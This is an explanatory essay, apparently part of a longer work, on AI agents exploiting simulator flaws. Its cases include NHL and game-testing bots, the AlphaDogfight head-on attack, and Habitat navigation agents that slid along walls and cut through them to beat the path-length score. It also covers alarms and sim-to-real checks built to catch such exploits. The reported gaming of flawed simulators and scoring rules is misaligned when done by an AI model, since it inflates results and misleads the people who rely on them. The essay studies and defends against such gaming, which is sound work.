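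Wuji, a system for testing the Chinese company NetEase's games, still rewards winning because some bugs appear only after a player has completed difficult tasks. It combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that pursues both progress in the game and exploration (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, *Wuji*, 2019). In tests on a simple game and two commercial ones, it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

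### Six ways past a goalkeeper

A search for high scores also tends to find the same exploit each time. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, ran into this problem at EA when testing the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained a forward to score against the goalkeeper, and limited the forward's reactions and movements so that a human player could copy whatever it learned. Twenty separate training runs produced only two strategies, a snapshot from the left and a backhand from the right. The search was unlikely to find a third until a developer fixed those two.

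The team solved this by no longer rewarding known tricks. After each training run, the program records the type of shot and the average position it came from. Later agents get no reward for the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on a single computer. When the team first showed the results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an old version of the game in which these exploits had not been fixed. The forward also learned to score without shooting, but the program missed those goals at first because it only recorded strategies that included a shot.

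Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't distinguish an exploit from a good shot that the designers intended, so a human expert has to review the list. They also acknowledge that it can't confirm a repair. A second search may miss an exploit that is still there, since two searches with different random seeds returned partly different lists.

Replaying the old agent against the repaired goalkeeper doesn't show whether the weakness is gone either. A trained policy fits the game's exact behaviour so closely that a slight change can make it fail even when the weakness remains. The correction test has the same problem, because a fixed plan that fails in a corrected simulator may have depended on the error or may only have needed small adjustments. Fuchs and colleagues have testers imitate the exploit by hand after a repair, because a person can make those adjustments.

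### Alarms that need no viewer

A bot can trigger a flaw without anyone noticing. *CCPT* (2022) describes bots that combine curiosity with imitation of human players, and counts the bugs that bots ran into separately from those that the system reported. Bots driven by curiosity alone ran into ten, and the system reported three. One glitch in the test environment let a bot jump endlessly in mid-air and get over a wall.

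An automatic alarm is a rule that a program checks during or after every run. Zheng and colleagues based Wuji's four rules on a study of 1,349 real bugs from commercial games. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) lists the bug types as crashes, stuck characters, logic errors and game balance problems.

Gordillo and colleagues used two alarms based on where their bots went. For the first, the designer draws a boundary around the area where players should stay and marks any regions inside it that should be out of reach. When a bot crosses one of these lines at a new point, the program saves its path. The second alarm counts how many runs end at each place, because an unusually high count suggests that bots get stuck there. It found every trap the team had planted as a test flaw, but it also flagged a pit that the designers had intended to trap players.

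A tester can write similar rules for physical quantities, since a simulator already computes most of them at each step. Take energy first. Let E be the energy that a robot has from its motion, its height and any stretched springs, and let W be the work that its motors and outside forces do on it during a step, leaving out gravity and the springs, which E already includes. Then

E_after − E_before ≤ W + a small tolerance

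Friction only reduces the energy gained. Suppose a 50-kilogram robot has motors that deliver at most 200 watts. Standing on a fixed floor, it can gain at most 20 joules in a tenth of a second. If it suddenly flies upward at 5 metres per second, it has gained 625 joules, and the alarm goes off.

A speed alarm compares the distance an object moves in one step with the farthest it could move in that time. If nothing in the scene can exceed 10 metres per second and a step lasts a hundredth of a second, a jump of more than 10 centimetres is an error. An overlap alarm measures how far two solid bodies have sunk into each other. Many engines need a little overlap to calculate contact forces, so the alarm has to allow a few millimetres, depending on the engine. An overlap alarm would probably have caught the soft robots that sank into the ground and vibrated across it.

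Box surfing would pass all of these checks. The seeker's push counts as work by its own motor, its speed is ordinary, nothing overlaps, and it stays inside the arena. Catching it requires a rule that an agent may push itself along only while it touches the floor, and somebody has to think of that rule first. Wrong parameters are even harder to catch. A robot on a floor with half the real friction breaks no law of physics, because slippery floors exist, so checks of this kind won't detect the error.

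### Language models as testers

Language models can look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a tester tried on two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN summarises the game state in words, suggests about five sensible actions and has GPT-4o choose one. After 20 actions without progress, it asks the model what might have gone wrong and whether a bug is the likely cause. Other monitors check for crashes and for actions that take far longer than usual.

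TITAN completed 95 percent of 20 tasks and detected 82 percent of the known bugs in them. It also found four new bugs. The team's own version of Wuji detected about 45 percent of the known bugs. Three professional testers who were new to these games completed every task but detected only about 18 percent. The comparison is rough because Wuji had at most an hour to learn each task and the paper's bug counts are inconsistent. TITAN's false alarm rate was 30 percent. Wang and colleagues note that a stricter time limit in the monitor would catch more problems but also raise more false alarms.

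Later tests used stronger models. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) assembled 30 games with 124 bugs verified by human experts, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60. At Riot Games, Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, had language models play an unpublished role-playing game that they could not have read about in training. The researchers planted one bug in each of 48 quests and also ran a clean version of every quest. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 bugs. A second model checked Astra's 67 reports, rejecting none and leaving one undecided. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted.

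Most of the planted bugs concerned quests and design, such as misleading directions or a key object in an unreachable place. The models played mainly through commands like "walk to this character", and the game's own code did the walking. Testing this way requires less work, but it is less likely to find an exploit that needs a strange sequence of small movements, like surfing on a box. The model that checked the reports could also read the game's source code and a list of the planted bugs, but nobody has such a list for a simulator that is supposed to match the real world.

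### Recognising broken physics on video

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, measured how well automatic methods recognise physics failures from the picture alone. They collected 1,000 video clips, mostly of games, half of which showed a failure. Gravity violations, such as a police car hovering over a street, made up 40 percent of the failures, and violations of Newton's laws made up another 28 percent. In one example of the latter, a stationary kayak moves forward because somebody runs inside it, which is the same error as surfing on a box. Objects passing through each other accounted for 13 percent of the failures.

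The most accurate way to detect whether a clip contained any failure was to have Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how natural the motion looked. This method was right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Based on the published precision and recall, it caught about 311 of the 500 failures and wrongly flagged about 119 of the 500 normal clips.

Results were better when Li and colleagues asked which physical law a clip broke. With a prompt that had Gemini work out the relevant rules itself before judging the clip, it scored 89.5 percent, raising no false alarms but missing 21 percent of the failures. The better score is odd because the question was more demanding, but the prompts also differed, and their wording may explain much of the gap. Some methods did better on clips with several failures. PhyGenEval, which checks a video against physical common sense in three stages,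 scored 76.3 percent on these clips and 67 percent on the others, though only 39 clips had more than one failure.

These figures probably overstate how well the methods would detect exploits, even if newer models would do better. The faulty clips, which made up half the sample, were largely ones that people had posted because the glitch was conspicuous. If only one plan in 100 were an exploit, and the yes-or-no method performed as well as it did on the clips, it would flag 62 of the 100 exploits in 10,000 plans, along with about 2,360 sound plans. A reviewer would have to examine about 39 flagged plans for each exploit found.

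## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the judgment of pilots

When an alarm flags a strange plan, an expert usually has to decide whether the plan is sound. Experienced fighter pilots faced that decision in August 2020, after an AI agent beat one of them in a simulated dogfight, a close-range gun battle, by flying straight at him. The attack might have depended on flaws in the simulator, or it might have been a good tactic that pilots learn to avoid for safety reasons.

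### The contest and its rules

DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials as a first step in Air Combat Evolution, a programme to build pilots' trust in AI. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) lists eight teams, which had less than a year to train their agents. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed Gamebreaker, also ran Air Combat Evolution.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and organised the contest (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought agents that the laboratory had written. In the final, in August 2020, they also fought each other, and the winner fought a human pilot. The final used an F-16 simulated with JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls.

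Lockheed Martin's team, which finished second, described the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). An agent could adjust the throttle and the surfaces that steer the aircraft fifty times per simulated second. It received the position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft, and its own fuel level, all without sensor error.

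The simulator fired no bullets. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from the agent's nose. The damage depended only on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate was therefore zero at 3,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, and the gun had no effect at closer range. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. A collision was not listed as a way for a fight to end.

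### The attack at the first pass

Heron Systems, a 30-person company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won 5–0 against a pilot with the call sign Banger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 instructor course. DeMay and colleagues attribute both wins to very accurate gun attacks from the front, which often killed Banger at the merge, the moment when two fighters first pass each other.

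The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how the agent immediately turned toward its enemy, flew directly at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

The scoring formula explains why this scored so well. If the distance between two aircraft shrinks by v feet per second, an agent that keeps its nose on the target from 3,000 feet down to 500 does damage for 2,500/v seconds at an average rate of one half, for a total of 1,250/v. When both aircraft fly at about 425 miles per hour, v is about 1,250, so one perfect pass does about 1 unit of damage, enough to destroy an aircraft that starts with 1 unit of health. Most of the damage comes late in the pass, so an agent that breaks off at 2,000 feet does only 16 percent of it.

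The opponent can fire in the same way, so the aircraft with the better aim wins. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that in many fights with Lockheed's agent, both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage. Heron's agent won when the nose of Lockheed's aircraft was off by one degree.

Lockheed's agent also learned to attack head-on. It switched between three policies, two of which earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any direction. The attack was therefore not peculiar to Heron's network. But both teams trained on the same gun model and the same perfect data, so the fact that both agents learned it is no evidence that it would work in a real fight.

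### Three possible flaws

The head-on attack is a simulator exploit only if correcting the simulator removes the attack's advantage over ordinary tactics. Critics identified three features of the simulator that might need correcting.

Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator and graduate of the Air Force Weapons School, called the agent's aiming "superhuman". But he also told viewers that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). Venable (2020), who served 25 years in the Air Force, made the same objection in *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?*

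Small errors matter because the cone is so narrow. At 1,000 feet, it reaches only about 17 feet to either side of its centre. If the opponent is moving across the line of sight at 200 feet per second and the agent's data are a tenth of a second old, the agent points 20 feet behind the target and does no damage. A tester can add realistic errors and delays to the data and run the fights again. DARPA planned to include corrupt data and the time lags of a real radar in later stages of the programme, according to an *Economist* article reposted in the forum thread *Falcon 4 in the real world* (2020).

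The agent should also be retrained on the poorer data, because a network can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the tactic would still work. EA's testers had this problem with their repaired goalkeeper.

The second suspected flaw is that the simulator did not model collisions. A real pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, and two pilots who keep aiming at each other may collide. Lockheed's two shooting policies had no penalty for getting too close. Its third policy did, but only to stop the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing from behind.

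By a rough calculation, much of the attack's value may come from flying so close. The calculation assumes that the same two aircraft each fly at 425 miles per hour and that the opponent flies straight on. An agent that turns as hard as an F-16 can, at nine times the force of gravity, needs nearly two seconds to move 500 feet to the side. To pass at that distance, it has to turn away when the aircraft are still about 2,300 feet apart, after doing less than a tenth of the possible damage. If it passes within 100 feet instead, it can hold its aim until the aircraft are about 1,000 feet apart and do roughly 60 percent of the possible damage.

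To test this, the organisers could count a collision as a loss for both sides, add a risk from debris, and retrain the agents. If the retrained agents still won with head-on attacks, the absence of these dangers would not explain the original agents' success.

The gun model is the third candidate. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target, but an agent in the simulator had to point directly at it. The simulated bullets also had no scatter, and the target took the full damage for its distance at every moment it was inside the cone.

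The model was partly realistic. Integrated Publishing's *Figure 9-14 Guns Envelope*, a page from a US Navy training manual, explains that a gun is most likely to kill when the shooter can track the target, because the target then stays in the line of fire longest. The simulator included this effect, since damage built up with time. Testing the rest of the model would mean replacing the cone with a model that follows each bullet, checking that model against firings at real targets, and scoring the same attacks again.

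### A tactic that training rules forbid

The U.S. Air Force does not allow its pilots to practise this attack. *AFI11-214* (2020) requires a pilot in training to stop a gun attack inside 9,000 feet if the attacker is within 45 degrees of the target's nose, and it normally requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so a pilot who followed the 9,000-foot rule could never use it head-on.

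These rules exist for safety and don't imply that the attack fails. The Navy manual says the gun can be "lethal from any angle", and another page of it from Integrated Publishing explains that head-on attacks are banned because of the danger of a mid-air collision. Integrated Publishing's *Air Combat Maneuvering* explains that the 500-foot distance is a training rule, and that in real combat a pilot must also consider what the enemy can do.

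Banger said after the fights that the agent had gained from not sharing the habits these rules create. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) adds that even when he had the chance to shoot from the front, he manoeuvred for a position behind the agent instead, and the agent fired first.

A pilot who follows peacetime safety rules is probably not flying the best plan for a war, which complicates the comparison with the best ordinary plan. The 5–0 score therefore reflects both the strength of the agent and how much the rules limited the pilot.

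Pilots could separate the two by fighting the agent without the rules, once they had practiced enough in the simulator to know how the simulated gun works. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* reported that DARPA intended to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base, where other pilots could try to beat the agents. Banger survived longer in each of his five fights, and in the last he used hard turns to stay away from the agent's nose, although he never hit the agent.

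The equipment also affected the result. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset, which Bell said put him at a disadvantage, but Banger could also make turns at nine times the force of gravity without feeling them.

Even with perfect physics, an air force might not want this tactic. Bell said that the agent would take a 51 percent chance of a kill at the merge. That is sensible in a tournament, where a destroyed aircraft is back for the next fight. If a real aircraft were lost every time the attack failed, its chance of surviving ten such attacks would be about 1 in 800. The fault would then lie in the agent's goal, not the simulator. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to give more weight to its own safety.

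### What expert review could and could not establish

Javorsek, who had flown the F-16, said the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about", The Next Web reported. He had noticed "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights and warned that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". Mock concluded that the AI worked in one specific scenario.

The pilots' review was useful because it turned general unease into specific doubts, each of which suggests a test. The pilots knew what information a real cockpit lacks and which rules Banger was following, so they raised doubts that a computer scientist with only the scores could easily have missed.

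But no pilot could confirm the suspicion by watching the recordings. A recording contains only what the simulator calculated, so it would look the same whether the gun model was accurate or badly wrong. It can show that the agent held its nose within one degree of the target for a second and a half, but not whether real bullets would have hit.

Some errors are invisible even to an expert. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. These differences grew over thousands of steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team retrained its agent with rounded inputs and outputs to make the results agree. The differences were not an exploit, but they make a single recorded fight weak evidence for or against a tactic.

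Reviewers also lose some independence if they helped build the agent. At Lockheed, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks during training, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. Heron reviewed its agent's flights with a subcontractor to find weaknesses, as Host reported in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. Such reviews can improve an agent, but the reviewers' later approval is weaker evidence because the team has already shaped the agent to satisfy them.

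Experts can also raise a false alarm about a good plan. The best-known example is from a March 2016 match in the board game Go between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would almost never have played at that stage. Expert commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to regard the move as brilliant.

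The commentators could correct their judgment because Go has no reality gap. The program's model of the rules was exact, so a move that won in the model also won in the real game. In air combat, another thousand simulated victories for Heron's agent would not have reduced the doubts about the gun. Move 37 is a good reason not to dismiss a strange manoeuvre, but it doesn't justify trusting one that has only worked in a simulator.

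Expert judgment is most useful when it leads to an experiment. During the trials, the organisers sent in a simulated cruise missile, which flies a fixed path and is a simpler target than a fighter. The agents had beaten it in an earlier round but now struggled because they had since trained for harder opponents. Christopher DeMay, who ran the laboratory's part of the programme, told *The Economist* that a human pilot would have had no problem. Staff officers who review machine-made battle plans can likewise name a situation that worries them, but someone has to test the planner in it.

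### The X-62A flights

The programme then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that carries safety pilots who can switch the AI off. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew their agents on it in December 2022. The programme's new manager, Ryan Hefron, said they had no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not disclose the differences, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them would have affected the head-on attack.

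On these flights, the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Flying a real aircraft could reveal errors in the flight model, such as a wrong response to the controls, but not errors in the gun model, because a computer still determined who had been hit.

In 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The Air Force has not published how many of those changes corrected problems caused by simulator errors. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said that engineers could update an agent with data from one X-62A flight and fly it again within hours.

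The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not reveal who won.

These passes were close enough for the gun simulated in 2020 to do damage, but the aircraft were twenty times as far apart as in the closest passes by Heron's agent. The flights showed that an AI could fly safely near a crewed fighter, but not whether the tactic that beat Banger would work. Nobody is likely to test that tactic in full with people on board.

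### From simulated targets to real sensors

Later projects dealt with some of the other doubts. In Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that dozens of agents trained in simplified simulators with randomized conditions, and the best moved up to increasingly detailed ones. Before the flights, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents then flew the X-62A in the autumn of 2025.

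Most of the agents' manoeuvres were familiar, but some were not. On one flight an agent had to turn left. A pilot would bank left and pull back on the stick, but the agent banked right and pushed forward, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive. The flight showed that the aircraft could perform the manoeuvre, but not whether it would defeat a real missile, because the missile was simulated and an agent can exploit a flaw in a missile model just as it can in a gun model.

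The participants judged the project by whether the agents' behaviour carried over from the simulator to the aircraft, and concluded that it did. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the students also gave feedback on new software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. The software automates a comparison that robotics researchers make when they run the same policy in simulation and on a real machine.

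The most direct test of the objection about perfect information came in April 2026. In a project called Have Heat, an AI agent flew the X-62A on 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The agent tracked the target with data from an infrared sensor on its own aircraft, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. The flights show that an agent can reach an intercept position with real sensor data, which is easier than holding a gun within one degree of an enemy that is trying to escape.

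The Air Force is now extending this work beyond its single test aircraft, the X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of a group of converted F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported in October that the organisers of a research symposium had wanted three ideas for X-62A flights in 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30.

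Mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters have become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next step is combat beyond visual range. That kind of combat depends on sensors and long-range missiles. As long as the missiles in the tests are simulated, a computer model will still determine which aircraft they hit.

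## Robots that slid along simulated walls

Nobody is likely to test Heron's head-on attack against a crewed aircraft, but researchers can drive a small wheeled robot across a room hundreds of times and compare each run with the same run in a simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, did this for Habitat, a simulator in which software agents learn to navigate scanned buildings. They found that some agents had learned to take shortcuts by driving into walls.

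### How the slide worked

The task gives an agent a camera, its own exact position and the position of a goal. At each step the agent turns 30 degrees left or right, moves forward 25 centimetres, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

When a forward move would have ended inside an obstacle, Habitat moved the agent to the free point nearest the intended endpoint. An agent touching a flat wall and driving into it at a 30-degree angle therefore slid about 22 centimetres along it. At a small obstacle, the nearest free point could be around the edge, so the agent could get past without steering around it. A real robot makes no such progress because its bump sensor stops it on contact.

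Sliding was a deliberate feature. Game engines use it because it makes characters easier for people to steer, and several other research simulators enabled it by default.

The scoring then rewarded it. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, had recommended a measure that counts successes and marks them down for detours:

path-weighted success = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

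N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. Habitat measured each step of pᵢ as a straight line from the old position to the new one, even if the line ran through a wall. An agent that cut through enough corners could therefore get a pᵢ smaller than ℓᵢ.

### The same room twice

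Kadian and colleagues set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, in three arrangements from easy to hard. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They also gave the simulated agent the height, width and camera view of their robot, a LoCoBot. The same program controlled the robot and the simulated agent, and switching between them required changing one line.

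The researchers used reinforcement learning to train nine models for 500 million steps each in scans of other buildings. The models differed in their visual input (colour images, measured depth, or depth that a second network estimated from colour images), whether the training simulator allowed sliding, and how much random error it added to the agent's movements. They tested each model three times on each of five routes in each arrangement, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in the simulator. The robot runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

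To measure the agreement, the team calculated what they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, where sᵢ is model i's score in simulation, rᵢ its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

A value near 1 means that models with better simulated scores also do better on the robot, in proportion. A value near 0 means that the simulated scores say little about the real ones. These are the path-weighted scores:

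| What the model saw | Movement error in training | Trained with sliding | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | half | no | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | full | no | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | half | no | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | full | no | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Colour | half | no | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | full | no | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
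| Depth | none | yes | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth | none | yes | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | none | yes | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The last three rows give a small example. With sliding on, the simulated scores are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, which differ from their average by −0.067, +0.033 and +0.033. The robot scores differ from their own average by +0.03, −0.03 and 0. The products of these pairs add up to −0.003, and the denominator is about 0.0035, so the coefficient is −0.87. The two models that scored higher in simulation did worse on the robot than the third. With sliding off, the same calculation gives +0.84.

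Over all nine models, the coefficient for path-weighted success was 0.603 with sliding on and 0.875 with it off. For plain success, turning sliding off raised it from 0.18 to 0.844. The 0.18 was so low partly because all but one of the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, so their scores there barely differed, while success rates on the robot varied widely.

With sliding on, the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. With sliding off, it put 5 in the wrong order, and the remaining mistakes were smaller. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of such mistakes with the mean maximum rank violation. For each of the nine models, this takes the largest difference in real score between that model and any model the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the models. For the scores in the table,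 turning sliding off reduces it from about 0.11 to 0.04.

### How much of this was cheating?

Kadian and colleagues blame the poor predictions largely on agents that learned to exploit the simulator, and write that such policies "fail disastrously" in the real world. Their scores don't show a disastrous failure. The three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. This doesn't show that sliding helped, because the groups also differed in their simulated movement error.

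The clearest example of an exploit is the model that used estimated depth and trained with sliding. In the original simulator it beat its counterpart, which trained without sliding and with full movement error, by 0.80 to 0.75. It lost to that counterpart by 0.58 to 0.66 on the robot, and lost again in the simulator once the team switched sliding off. This reversal fits the definition of an exploit if the counterpart counts as the ordinary plan. Picking the simulator's top scorer would still have selected the best model on the robot, which ranked first with sliding on or off, but its lead with sliding on was only 0.01.

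Sliding also inflated the scores of models that had never trained with it, because they could still slide along walls after collisions during testing. The colour model with full movement error scored 0.69 with sliding on and 0.42 with it off.

### Two warnings that needed no robot

A recorded path shorter than the shortest possible route proves there is an error somewhere, and a program can check for such paths after every run. The path-weighted score doesn't reveal them because it is capped at 1. If the shortest route is 5 metres and the recorded path is 4.5, the run scores 5/5, the same as a perfect legal run. A tester has to compare the raw lengths instead, allowing for the 20 centimetres by which an agent may stop short of the goal.

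The check also misses many slides. An agent that saves half a metre at a corner and wastes a metre elsewhere has a path of ordinary length. A stricter check tests each step and flags any where the straight line from start to end crosses an obstacle. Anderson and colleagues had also suggested reporting how often an agent touches obstacles, and a high count would have drawn attention to the walls.

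This check, like an alarm for impossible speed or energy, needs a limit that somebody can calculate, but nobody knows the best achievable score for many plans, including most battle plans.

Another way to get a warning is to remove one convenience of the simulator and rank the models again. Turning off sliding moved the estimated-depth model from a tie for second place to sixth. That was a reason to distrust its original score before running the robot, although the new score was wrong too. In the hardest room, the model scored 0.81 with sliding, 0.27 without it and 0.58 on the robot. A change in rank shows that a result depends on the convenience, but someone still has to find out which version of the simulator is closer to reality.

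A tester can list such conveniences in advance. The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public contest for navigation agents, let agents slide along walls, know their exact position and move with perfect precision. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) announced the removal of all three. The winning team then reached the goal in only 28 percent of runs. Because the organisers made these changes together, that figure doesn't show how much earlier success had depended on sliding. Some of Kadian's co-authors also disabled sliding in a later study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), so that agents could not cheat.

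### What nine models in one room can establish

Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine models. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and the one around 0.844 from 0.41 to 0.97. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't make the improvement an accident, because both correlations use the same robot runs. The models also shared one network design and one training method, and they drove in one room among boxes that the sensors could easily detect.

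Kadian and colleagues chose the new settings using the same data that they used to judge them. They tried eleven levels of movement error, each with sliding on and off, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. Picking the best of 22 results overstates the correlation, just as picking the best of many plans overstates how good that plan is. The overstatement is probably small here, because the winning combination had no movement error, like the original simulator. The whole gain therefore came from turning sliding off, which the team had a physical reason to do.

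A simulator that looks more realistic can be less accurate. The team based the simulated movement error on measurements of a real robot, but with sliding off, adding it generally made the predictions worse. They suspect that the noise model was too simple or that the original measurements did not fit their robot and room.

The coefficient also describes models on average. When Kadian and colleagues calculated it for individual routes, the simulator could not reliably predict how a model would do on the robot, which is a serious limit when checking a single plan for a single place.

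### Matching the simulation to the test

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) applied the coefficient to robot arms and hands. It compared five pre-trained networks that turn camera images into a form a robot policy can use. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots. The correlation was 0.895 when the simulations copied the real tasks, camera positions and amount of training data.

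The simulated scores came from policies trained on simulated demonstrations, and the real scores came from different policies trained on real ones. The study could therefore help someone choose a network, but not approve a policy. When the team ran the simulation-trained policies on the hardware, those that had picked up a bottle in 70 to 87 percent of simulated attempts never succeeded. Only navigation transferred well, with the best policy succeeding in 90 percent of real runs, compared with 60 percent in simulation.

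Researchers now run the same kind of paired test on general robot policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Jain and colleagues built simulations from short videos of six real scenes and found an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real performance, with 0.81 in the worst scene. On LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all of the same policies succeeded 90 to 95 percent of the time, although some performed well on the real robot and others poorly. LIBERO's success rates were therefore a poor guide to real performance, as Habitat's were in 2019.

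Results still depend heavily on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies on nine tabletop tasks and reports average correlations between simulated and real scores of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 for three simulators. For the simulator that averaged 0.73, the correlation was 0.99 when the testers reworded the instructions, but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting and appearance of the scene. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 for nine models, with the largest losses on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact. Contact is a known weak point of simulators. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the simulated ranking of five models followed the real one after they repaired a contact error. *RoboWorld* (2026),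 which uses a learned simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard of eight policies.

### A good ranking can hide a bad score

If a simulator adds 0.3 to every policy's success rate, the correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't change. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation, although comparisons between policies still held on the real robot. Among paired runs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in the simulator and 10 only on the robot. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily.

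Accurate absolute scores matter most when the question is safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real results for tasks completed safely. Its simulator ranked three policies in the same order as the real robot in every matched setting, but it could not predict how unsafe each one was. Some simulators get absolute scores roughly right. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), simulated and real scores differ by no more than 0.05 in most of the 22 combinations of robot and task.

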